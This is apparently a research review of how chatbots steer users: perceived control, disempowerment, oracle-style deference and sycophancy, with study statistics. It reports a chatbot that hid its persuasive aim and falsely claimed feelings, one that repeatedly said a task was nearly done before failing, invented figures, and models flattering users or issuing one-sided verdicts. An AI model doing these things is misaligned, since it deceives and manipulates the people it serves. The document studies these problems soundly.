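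Both of Day's strategies were manipulative by the secrecy test, but most of its questions were not manipulative by the reasoning test, because people could think about them, refuse to answer or ask something else. Day's claims to have feelings seem closer to manipulation than anything in the strategies the researchers hid. Day had instructions to present itself as someone who could feel pain, and one participant believed she had hurt its feelings and felt she had to make up for it.

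## Does a chatbot that leads make people feel less in control, or trust it less?

Day's users could not see its strategy, but a chatbot can also lead openly, by asking the questions. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions*, Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2025) tested this with 12 Japanese participants, who each answered 18 emails. They wrote six replies unaided. For another six, they wrote a prompt and an AI turned it into a draft. For the other six, the AI read the incoming email and asked them questions. For example, when an email asked an employee to look after a company's fixed assets, the AI asked whether the employee was willing and offered "yes" and "no" as answers. Participants could add their own answers, skip questions and edit the resulting draft.

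After each set of emails, participants rated how much they felt they had written the replies themselves (termed "sense of agency" in the study) and how much they had controlled the content. Both ratings were lowest when the AI asked the questions.

| When the AI asked the questions | Compared with writing unaided | Compared with prompting the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | Lower (*r* = 0.88) | Lower (*r* = 0.77) |
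| Sense of control | Lower (*r* = 0.88) | Lower (*r* = 0.56) |
| Speed (characters of the reply per second) | Higher (*d* = 1.38) | Higher (*d* = 0.65) |
| Workload | Lower (*d* = 1.12) | Lower (*d* = 0.81) |
| Satisfaction | Higher (*d* = 2.39) | Higher (*d* = 0.72) |
| Quality, as rated by 18 other people | Higher (*d* = 1.21) | No significant difference |

The figures in brackets are effect sizes. *r* is on a scale from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call 0.5 large. *d* is a difference in standard deviations, and 0.8 usually counts as large. Twelve people is a small sample, but they agreed closely. Their rankings of the three methods on sense of agency scored 0.95 for agreement, where 1 would mean that everyone put the methods in the same order.

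So people felt less in control, even though the work went faster, took less effort and satisfied them more. Being asked questions may not have caused this, because participants also typed much less when they answered questions than when they wrote prompts. Miura and colleagues suggest that this may be why they felt less like authors. Having people answer the AI's questions in full sentences would help to separate the two explanations. The AI also took the initiative without clearly leading, so people can apparently feel less in control even when the conversation serves their own purpose, in this case getting a reply written.

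The laboratory setting may have exaggerated the effect, because participants were playing a role and answering emails that other people had received. In a second study, eight people used the tool for five days on their own formal emails. Three felt less agency and control, and one of them described a shift "from that of an author to that of an editor". The other five noticed no change, which they said was because the emails concerned their own affairs, or because they checked the drafts and replaced words they wouldn't normally use.

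### When the AI acts first

An AI that offers help before anyone asks can also make people doubt themselves. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, and others read that ChatGPT had offered it in a pop-up message. The pop-up made people feel their competence was more in question, though only by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They were also less willing to accept the help. An unrequested offer from a human colleague raised this sense of threat about three times as much, so people may tolerate more initiative from a chatbot than from a person.

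Asking permission made little difference. In a second experiment with 571 workers, an AI that offered to help and waited for an answer was about as threatening as one that had already drafted the presentation. Asking leaves the decision to the user, but the offer still implies that the user needs help. These were imagined scenarios, though, and the pop-up interrupted people who hadn't asked for anything. ChatGPT's closing offers come after the user has asked a question, so they may bother people less.

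People seem to mind an AI taking the lead less when they have decided in advance when it should. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) had 66 people solve sliding-block puzzles while their payment shrank with every second that passed and every move the AI made for them. A third of them had no help. Another third pressed a button when they wanted the AI to take over. The rest chose a time limit before each puzzle, and the AI stepped in automatically whenever they had done nothing for that long. The two groups with help did equally well, but those with the timer had a higher opinion of the AI.

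Other evidence is mixed. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites research by Adam and colleagues in which people felt more in control when they handed over a task themselves than when the software started the handover. But in the small experiment with Xiaohongshu posts, whether the chatbot spoke first made no significant difference to how in control people felt. That experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and its participants had no particular task in mind, so the chatbot wasn't interrupting any plan of theirs.

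### Satisfied but not in control

Satisfaction and perceived control also differed in a survey of 153 frequent chatbot users reported in *Verification Without Distrust*. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 4.22 and perceived control 3.33. The average difference between a person's two ratings was 0.72 times the standard deviation of those differences (*d* = 0.72).

The paper treats this as a sign that chatbots help people without making them feel in charge. That may be true, but the two ratings measure different things, so a 4 for satisfaction can't be compared directly with a 4 for control. A passenger might give a taxi ride 5 for satisfaction and 3 for control without wanting to drive. Asking the same people about a search engine or a word processor would show whether the gap is unusual. The correlation of 0.32 between the two ratings is more informative. It suggests that people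 who felt more in control tended to be more satisfied, but that many satisfied users did not feel in control.

Trust and four habits of oversight (double-checking answers, asking for improvements, correcting mistakes and approving actions in advance) together explained only 14% of the variation in how much control people felt they had. Comfort with correcting the chatbot had the strongest link to perceived control (a correlation of 0.30), while double-checking had almost none (0.06). This may be because a correction changes what the chatbot does next, whereas checking an answer elsewhere does not. The researchers suspect that people would feel more in control if their corrections lasted, and some participants asked for this. But the researchers did not ask participants who usually led the conversation, so the survey can't show whether chatbots' questions and offers affect how much control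 people feel.

### Feeling more capable

Someone can feel less in control of a conversation with a chatbot but more in control of their life. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), from Google and the research firm Gemic, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. They collected video diaries and interviewed people for about two hours in their homes and offices. They defined agency as the ability to take meaningful action in the world, which they distinguished from feeling in control while using the technology. One parent had used a chatbot to learn about autism services and now felt able to test clinicians' expertise. The parent said of dealing with the clinicians, "I no longer feel that I'm out of control."

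Most participants described gains of this kind, which often mattered more to them than the chatbot's mistakes. Rhonda, a business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, and felt that chatbots had helped her go from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%, partly by helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

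Beacock and colleagues recruited people who used a chatbot every day, so their study probably missed people who had given up after a failure like Rhonda's. It shows that serious errors don't always drive people away, but not how often they do. Participants estimated the gains themselves, and Beacock and colleagues warn that some may be illusory.

People with unstable lives gained the most, such as a woman with several jobs and little support from family or friends. People who doubted their own judgement tended to defer to the chatbot. One of them kept revising work emails with ChatGPT, then blamed herself for the wasted time. A confident salesman switched to another chatbot when his ChatGPT conversation got stuck. So people who feel more capable because of a chatbot may not be more ready to take back the lead.

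One student in Miura and colleagues' five-day study experienced both benefits and drawbacks. She stopped putting off long emails, and a professor told her that her writing had become more polished. But she said answering the AI's questions felt "like an assembly line", and when a professor asked about something from their correspondence, she sometimes couldn't remember it.

### Does feeling in control show that one is?

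*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. In interviews, 21 of them described themselves as in control. One said that users "have to sort of lead the conversation more or control it".

In their transcripts, however, the chatbots' messages averaged 266 words and the users' 38. In 42 of the 75 conversations, the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages. When one participant mentioned feeling low, the chatbot asked what had been going on. It then asked whether the person's lethargy was physical or mental, and what a usual day looked like. By Whittaker and Stenton's rules, the chatbot would control most of an exchange like this.

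The 21 people may still be right. A chatbot doesn't take control by giving a long answer to a question, and 11 participants had explicitly asked for advice. Three others had looked for chatbots or prompts that would behave like a psychotherapist, and 82 of the 95 replies they received contained personal questions. They had chosen to answer questions turn after turn. Another participant told a chatbot to write less, and it did. People like these may control how the conversation works without leading many of its turns.

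Still, people's reports that they are in control are weak evidence that they are, because people can't report steering they haven't noticed. For example, most users of the bookselling chatbot that hid its aim noticed no bias. People can also feel less in control than they are. The email participants felt less in control when the AI asked questions, although they could skip any question and rewrite every word. Researchers could learn more by asking people right after each conversation who had led it, then comparing their answers with the transcript.

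People's belief that they are in control may also affect whom they blame for bad outcomes. Many of Volpato and colleagues' participants held users mainly responsible, because nobody had forced those users to follow the chatbot. The participants were mostly talking about users in general, and might feel differently if a chatbot had harmed them personally. But someone who holds this view could be slow to suspect a chatbot that had misled them.

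### The urge to resist

When people notice that someone is pushing them, they may feel what psychologists call reactance, an urge to resist when their freedom to choose seems under threat. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested how a chatbot's wording affects reactance. In the study, 158 Americans imagined ignoring good advice, for example by planning a fast-food dinner after learning that they had high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their minds in one of three styles. The direct chatbot told them what they should and should not do. The polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative. The third expressed disapproval as if by accident, hesitated and corrected itself.

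| | Direct | Polite | Slip and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt threat to freedom, from 1 to 7 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger, from 1 to 7 | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness, from 1 to 7 | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Responses that described changing the plan | 10.8% | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Responses that described no effect on the plan | 52.0% | 27.3% | 40.4% |

One person who got the direct version of the chatbot wanted to keep watching television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Others called it bossy or said it had made up its mind before the conversation began. The polite version made people feel freer, though it bored some.

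All three chatbots opposed the user's plan and proposed another, but they did so in different ways. The one that left people feeling freest also changed the most minds. Reactance may therefore protect people much less from a courteous chatbot than from a bossy one, and chatbots usually phrase their closing offers courteously.

The difference may not come from politeness alone, because some of the polite messages also gave a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, while the direct ones generally just gave orders. The average threat rating was below the middle of the scale for every style, so people generally did not find even the direct chatbot very threatening. Every chatbot in the experiment objected to the plan, so without a neutral one for comparison, we can't tell how much reactance any objection would cause. Real conversations also give people more ways to resist, as Yun and colleagues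 saw when some of Day's users began questioning it in return.

### From control to trust and reliance

The email experiment suggests that people feel less in control when a chatbot leads, at least when the AI's questions replace the user's own writing. There is weaker evidence that feeling less in control makes people trust the chatbot less, or that lower trust makes them rely on it less.

Some evidence links control with trust. Seventeen of Volpato and colleagues' participants said that learning to shape a chatbot's replies helped them trust it. One said that giving it specific instructions made them trust it "a bit more". But people who already trusted a chatbot may also have been more willing to spend time instructing it. A chatbot also doesn't necessarily lose trust by pursuing its own aim. The one in the eight-week persuasion experiment kept its users' trust, perhaps because its covert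 argument came up so rarely.

Trust is also a poor guide to whether people check what a chatbot tells them. In the survey of frequent users, 37% agreed that they generally trusted its answers, while 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01. When the researcher left out five people who gave the same answer to every question, it became −0.12, with a margin of error from −0.28 to 0.04. Users who trust the chatbot more may therefore check slightly less, but a strong relationship is unlikely given these results. The survey relied on people's reports of their own habits, and most respondents were students.

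Sal, a medical student in Beacock and colleagues' study, relied on a chatbot that he said he didn't trust. When he asked it for investment advice, it gave him an invented figure, which he noticed only after a long exchange. The error did not make him more cautious. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. By contrast, a participant in Miura and colleagues' study worried that she might come to trust the AI so much that she stopped reading the emails she sent.

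The puzzle experiment came closest to covering the whole path, because it varied how the AI's help began and measured both what people thought of the AI and how much they used it. People with the timer liked the AI more than people with the button did, but they did not use it more. In puzzles where the AI helped, it made an average of 21 moves for people with the timer and 24 for people with the button, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI always played the shortest solution, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would have accepted bad moves. Testing that would require an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, and a comparison between people who lead the exchange and people who are led.

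## What happens when users hand their decisions to a chatbot?

Some users hand the lead to the chatbot. For example, a user might ask a chatbot what to text a new girlfriend, send its answer, and come back for the next message. Under Whittaker and Stenton's rules, the user controls nearly every turn because the user asks all the questions. But the chatbot has the task initiative because its answers determine what the user does, and it didn't have to steer the user to gain that initiative.

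*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of this behaviour, covers 1.5 million conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. In the paper, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are the deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences.

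Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could distort the person's beliefs by convincing them that the area is scrubland when endangered species live there. It could distort their value judgement if they know what the forest is but are pressured, without noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come first. Or it could distort their action if they understand the forest and want to protect it, but have no time and ask the chatbot to write their comment to the planners, and the comment misstates their position.

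Losing a skill doesn't by itself count as disempowerment. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go. Someone can also be disempowered without losing any skills, like the person in the example, who could have written the comment without help.

### Potential and harm

Transcripts rarely show what a person values or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes how patients understand their own health. This creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor does exactly what the patient would want.

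The gap between potential and actual harm is wider for values and actions than for beliefs. A conversation gets a severe rating for beliefs if the chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information, which is already a failure, but it gets one for actions if the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, even if the decisions all turn out well.

The analysis was automated, and no researcher read the conversations. One Claude model screened out conversations that were irrelevant to the question, such as coding help, or in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what the user and the chatbot had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The summaries include short phrases that illustrate how people talked but are not exact quotations.

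The researchers compared some of the ratings with human ones, and over 95% were within one level of each other. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations that had moderate or severe signs of any kind. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise.

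| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each severe form therefore appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. At the rate for beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Potential to distort actions is the rarest form at the severe level but the most common at the other two levels. This is probably because a severe rating requires someone to hand over decisions in many areas of life, and a single conversation seldom covers that many.

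The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and below 1% of those about software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations.

Asking for advice is much more common than any of the severe patterns. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that in about 6% of conversations, people asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health or work. Even if every severe case came from one of these conversations, only about one in forty of them would be severe. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different months and used different definitions.

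### Scripts, verdicts and masters

In one group of severe cases, users had Claude write their romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the wording and emojis, told them how many hours to wait before replying, and estimated their chances. They sent the messages almost unchanged and came straight back for the next instruction. Other users did the same with job applications, break-ups and legal documents.

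Users also asked Claude for moral verdicts. For example, they described a quarrel with a partner and asked who was in the wrong. Having heard only one side, Claude called the partner "toxic" or "manipulative" and told the user to leave. Users rarely argued with these verdicts, but pushed back somewhat more often when Claude told them what to do.

The study also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority. Most often they treated it as an expert or mentor, which may be harmless, but in extreme cases they called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In the second most common pattern, users made Claude call *them* master. The researchers had not meant to count these conversations, so their figures overstate how often users submitted to Claude.

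Anthropic says this disempowerment came "from people voluntarily ceding" their agency, "and Claude obliging rather than redirecting", and stresses that these users were not passive victims of manipulation. A short test could easily miss this, because someone who asks for one text message at a time never openly asks the chatbot to decide for them. When *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of whether chatbots support people's agency, asked models to make an important life decision in a single message, the models consistently left the decision to the user. *HumanAgencyBench* therefore had to make the test harder by adding arguments for why the model should decide, such as the user's stress.

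### Regret and approval

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million. In 0.018%, or about 270, they seemed to have done something against their values. Typically they had sent a love interest, relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, and regretted it. Their complaints included "it wasn't me" and "you made me do stupid things". Most of those who had acted on false beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, expressed no regret and kept believing them.

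These figures probably understate the harm, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. But regret doesn't reliably show that a message was inauthentic. Many of these messages led to a rejection or a worse argument, and people also regret such messages when they wrote every word themselves. To help separate regret over the outcome from regret over inauthenticity, researchers could compare how people feel a month later about difficult messages they wrote alone and ones a chatbot wrote.

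Claude's users can rate conversations with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average where there were signs that users had acted against their values, but above average where users had acted on false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A rating given before the consequences arrive is therefore a poor guide to whether the advice was good. The data also can't show how the same people would have rated a reply that gave the decision back to them.

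If developers train on such ratings, they could teach a chatbot to take over more decisions. The researchers tested this with 360 invented conversations designed to get Claude to do so. They generated 32 replies to each and used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did little to change how common disempowering ones were, so that reward model didn't encourage the habit but wouldn't have corrected it either.

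### A rise with several possible causes

The researchers rated more than 500,000 conversations that users had sent to Anthropic by giving a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The rise continued for months, so the new models can't fully explain it. Conversations about personal subjects also became more common, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so that shift explains at most part of the rise.

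People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or they may have behaved as before while only the mix of rated conversations changed. Suppose 5 of every 100 rated conversations have this potential and 40 are complaints about plain mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, those 5 conversations are now out of 80, and the rate rises from 5% to 6.3% with no change in how people behave. Following the same people for several years would avoid much of this problem.

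### Asking an oracle

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) followed the same people over time in *LLMs as Oracles*, but only 52 of them. In the paper's terms, people use a chatbot as an oracle when they ask it to settle a subjective personal question for them. The researchers contrast each kind of oracle request with one that leaves the judgement to the user.

| What the user is trying to do | Asking an oracle | Asking for help with one's own thinking |
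|---|---|---|
| Understand oneself or someone else | Interpreter: "Does this text mean that she is upset?" | Contextualizer: what are some ways to read this text? |
| Judge what is right or reasonable | Evaluator: was my manager unfair? | Deliberator: what would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
| Choose what to do | Decision-maker: plan my evening | Strategist: what could I do this evening? |
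| Express oneself | Ghost-writer: write to her and say I can't come | Editor: make my draft warmer |

The comparison with oracles is partly a warning. Cheng and colleagues argue that traditional oracles were useful because their answers were vague. People had to work out what the answer meant, and they learned from their reaction what they already wanted. Some people use a coin flip this way, and realize when the coin lands that they were hoping for the other side. A chatbot gives a specific, confident answer, so the person has less to work out.

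Cheng and colleagues used a Google model to label messages, and its labels matched those of each of two human labellers a little under three-quarters of the time. They first applied the model to WildChat and to ThoughtTrace, a collection of conversations from 1,058 people in 2026. In both, more than 90% of the personal questions about how to understand or judge something were oracle requests, compared with roughly half of those about what to do or say.

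The 90% figure probably reflects how people talk as much as how they use chatbots. When people ask a friend about a text message, they usually ask what it means rather than for several possible interpretations, and they may then disagree with the answer. Cheng and colleagues point out that they measured only what people asked for, not what they did with the answers.

Other evidence suggests that people often do act on the answers. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) report a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. After a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about a personal matter, such as their health, 75% reported following its advice. The advice did not improve their well-being.

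### Fifty-two people's histories

Cheng and colleagues studied 52 Americans who uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories to a tool that labelled every message. The participants had sent 140,834 messages between December 2022 and August 2026. When the researchers compared each person with their own earlier behaviour, the odds that a personal question was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who began by asking half of their personal questions this way would reach 58% after one year and 73% after three.

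Their messages also doubled each year, and their oracle requests slightly more than doubled. Oracle requests didn't clearly rise as a share of everything they typed, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing, but the share did rise when writing was left out. In WildChat, which covers only April 2023 to May 2024, the overall share stayed level, although requests to interpret people and situations became more common.

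These 52 people are not typical, because Cheng and colleagues selected people who regularly asked chatbots about personal matters, and most of those who qualified never finished the study. The chatbots also improved a great deal over those years, which would make it reasonable to ask more of them. The increase is therefore good evidence that these people's habits changed, but weaker evidence about why they changed or about other users.

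One reason may be that people expect more definite answers from a machine. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a decision they were unsure about. When people believed they were talking to an AI, 20.0% of their messages were oracle requests, compared with 11.1% when they believed they were talking to another participant. But the other participant was actually an AI told to act like a person, so its replies were different too. The shares were already 16.9% and 7.9% after a single reply, which suggests that expectations play some part, though that reply could also have caused the difference.

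Before they saw the results, the 52 donors ranked eight chatbot roles by how often they used them. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent use, while random guessing would have produced six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, but it was first. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a moral question second, but it was second to last.

Embarrassment or a misunderstanding of the categories could explain some of this. The tool described the two styles as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather belong to the second. But 35 of the 52 expressed surprise at their results and nearly all accepted them as accurate, which suggests that many hadn't noticed the habit. One wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!"

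Twenty-five participants thought they used AI about the right amount, 23 too much and four too little. Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, though nobody checked whether they did. When Cheng and colleagues asked how a chatbot should answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal mix of direction and help with their own thinking, 22 leaned towards help and six towards direction.

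### The case for deferring

Philosophers have long debated when it makes sense to adopt someone else's judgement in place of one's own. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the main argument for doing so, which is that if an adviser is right more often than you are, you will be right most often by following the advice without mixing in your own opinion.

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions an adviser is right 90% of the time, you are right 70% of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's. You will disagree on 34% of questions, and the adviser will be right in about four-fifths of those disagreements. If you always defer, you are right 90% of the time. If you keep your own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, you are right only 80% of the time.

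Many people might gain by deferring to chatbots about money. In a study described by MIT Sloan, 1,000 adults wrote requests for advice on spending and investing, and researchers simulated the results of following the chatbots' answers for a lifetime. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, most of the simulated people over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million. About 40% of the people who wrote the requests had less than $10,000. This comparison makes the advice look more effective than it would be in practice, because real people don't follow advice every month as the simulated people did. Still, the advice seems to have been broadly sound.

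Many users also have no one better to ask. Anthropic found that some people asked Claude for guidance because they couldn't get or afford a professional, so their alternative to following a chatbot's advice may be guessing.

Deferring can also be a free choice. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose relationships in which the other person decides. *Who's in Charge?* doesn't treat deference as disempowering in itself, and allows that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Deferring also seems sensible during stressful periods, provided they are temporary. One of Cheng and colleagues' donors asked AI to decide things at such times and went back to working them out alone when life calmed down.

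### The reply

Lange rejects full deference to AI, even on questions of fact. The user may have information that the AI lacks, and an AI's success elsewhere can lead people to assume that it has taken everything into account. He thinks people should treat its answer as one strong reason to weigh alongside their own. On his view, they would defer unless the question falls outside the AI's proven strengths, there are signs of bias or repeated error, an equally reliable source disagrees, or they have evidence that the AI probably hasn't considered. This fits the arithmetic above, where overruling the adviser did harm only because the disagreements were chosen at random. Someone who overrules it only when they have information it lacks can be right more than 90% of the time.

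At least two of Lange's exceptions usually apply to personal questions. Users nearly always know things about their own lives that they haven't told the chatbot. There is also no agreed way to judge answers to questions such as whether to leave a husband, so nobody can say how often chatbots get them right, and the argument from track records lacks evidence.

Deferring to a chatbot on moral questions raises a further objection, which would hold even if the chatbot had excellent judgement. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, point out that it is odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so. Some philosophers think that deferring in this way stops people from growing morally, and others think it is inauthentic. It is different if the friend gives reasons and you find them convincing, because the judgement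 is then yours. *AI as IA* (2025) raises a similar concern. Nobody would blame a man for leaving most of his investments to a trusted adviser, human or artificial, but it is more troubling if he always accepts the advice of a moral adviser on his phone without hesitation, because his own ability to reason about moral questions could waste away.

Landes and colleagues tested whether people weigh a chatbot's reasons or just defer to it when making everyday choices between their own interest and other people's. Advice labelled as an AI's persuaded participants as much as the same kind of advice labelled as a philosopher's, although they trusted the human more. The chatbot was equally persuasive whether its earlier advice had been good or irrelevant. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have put them off. Landes and colleagues conclude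 that people accept whatever seems good enough at the time. But most people already know the arguments for and against a small act of generosity, so a recommendation without reasons may have been enough to remind them.

A chatbot may still sometimes be right to challenge someone's values. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), on AI as a moral assistant, opposes leaving moral judgements to a machine, partly because someone would have to choose which ethical theory it applied. But it also argues that an assistant can hardly improve people if it only holds them to the principles they already accept. *Who's in Charge?* defers more to the user, holding that people must discover their values for themselves. Taken literally, its definition would count a man as empowered if he valued obedience in a wife and acted on that value. Excluding conversations with malicious intent removes only the most obvious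 cases of this kind.

The argument from free choice is weaker if people don't know what they are choosing. Most of Cheng and colleagues' donors misjudged what they mainly used chatbots for, and after seeing their histories, nearly half thought they used AI too much. People can also hand over decisions gradually, without ever choosing to. Those who had Claude write their romantic messages asked for one text at a time, and probably none of them decided to let a chatbot conduct a relationship. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that such individual decisions add up, because each one helps create the situation in which the person makes the next. This is plausible but untested, since the study looked at each conversation separately.

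Most personal decisions involve some questions on which it is reasonable to defer to a chatbot and others on which it is not. Whether to leave a job depends partly on what similar jobs pay and how long people take to find one, which a chatbot may well know more about than the user. It also depends on how much security the user would give up for more interesting work, which only the user can say. A chatbot that answers "yes, resign" has settled both questions. The financial advice did the same when it kept recommending safe places for savings, although only a fifth of the people had asked about saving. How much to spend now and how much to keep for old age depends partly on what someone wants from life, and some of the simulated millionaires might have preferred to spend more now.

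## Is a chatbot that always follows the user safer?

A chatbot that always follows the user can still do harm by agreeing with them. The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The user had chosen the subject and asked the question, and GPT-4o took their side without trying to steer the conversation.

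Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. A chatbot can follow the user's lead without being sycophantic, by answering the question they asked and telling them when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot can also flatter people while contradicting them. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it is flattering them even though it disagrees.

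### Why approval rewards agreement

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gives the usual explanation for sycophancy in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. She says users tend to like models that tell them they are great, so a company that trains on people's ratings can easily make its model too flattering. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people did rate sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher.

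Ratings also miss most of the harm. People usually rate advice about a quarrel before they have acted on it, and the other person in the quarrel never rates it. Anthropic's users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations that could disempower them. Training for engagement would also reward agreement, if agreement brings people back. The experiments compared replies and did not train any models on the ratings, so it is an inference that such training would make chatbots more agreeable. OpenAI's own explanation of GPT-4o's flattering update supports that inference.

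### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta endorsed a person's actions. The models did so in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a dispute and other users judged them to be in the wrong. They also endorsed the person's actions in 47% of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. For 3,027 requests for advice, the researchers report that the models' endorsement rate was 48% above the human rate of 39%.

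The paper's headline finding is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The 49 looks like the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it a gap in percentage points. A percentage increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero because the researchers chose only posts whose writers had lost the vote.

The percentages also leave out replies that took no clear side. The typical model took a side on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. A model that endorsed 47% of those would have endorsed about 10% of the full set, which is still worrying. The models belong to GPT-4o's generation, so newer ones may behave differently.

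### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

The experiments on people are stronger evidence, because their results don't depend on how common sycophancy is. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a single reply. The disputes were adapted from Reddit posts where users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. In all three, some participants got replies that endorsed their behaviour and others got replies that disapproved of it. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were in the group whose behaviour was endorsed, on scales from 1 to 7.

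| Effect of sycophantic replies | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
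| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, perhaps because people knew more about it and had already made up their minds, but they were still large enough to matter after one conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing replies. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

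A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how people judged the dispute. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI rather than a person, but this made no significant difference to their judgment either. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and the replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

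The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of each gap came from agreement and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval. There is also no way to know who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and a chatbot that disapproved of everyone would have been wrong about them.

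After a single interaction, participants in the experiments said how likely they were to return to the chatbot with similar questions. Despite the paper's title, this does not measure dependence in the sense of finding it hard to do without the chatbot, since people may plan to return just because they liked it. The result shows that agreement makes a chatbot more attractive, which could be a first step towards dependence, but only a study that followed people for months could show whether dependence develops.

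### Nineteen people's conversations

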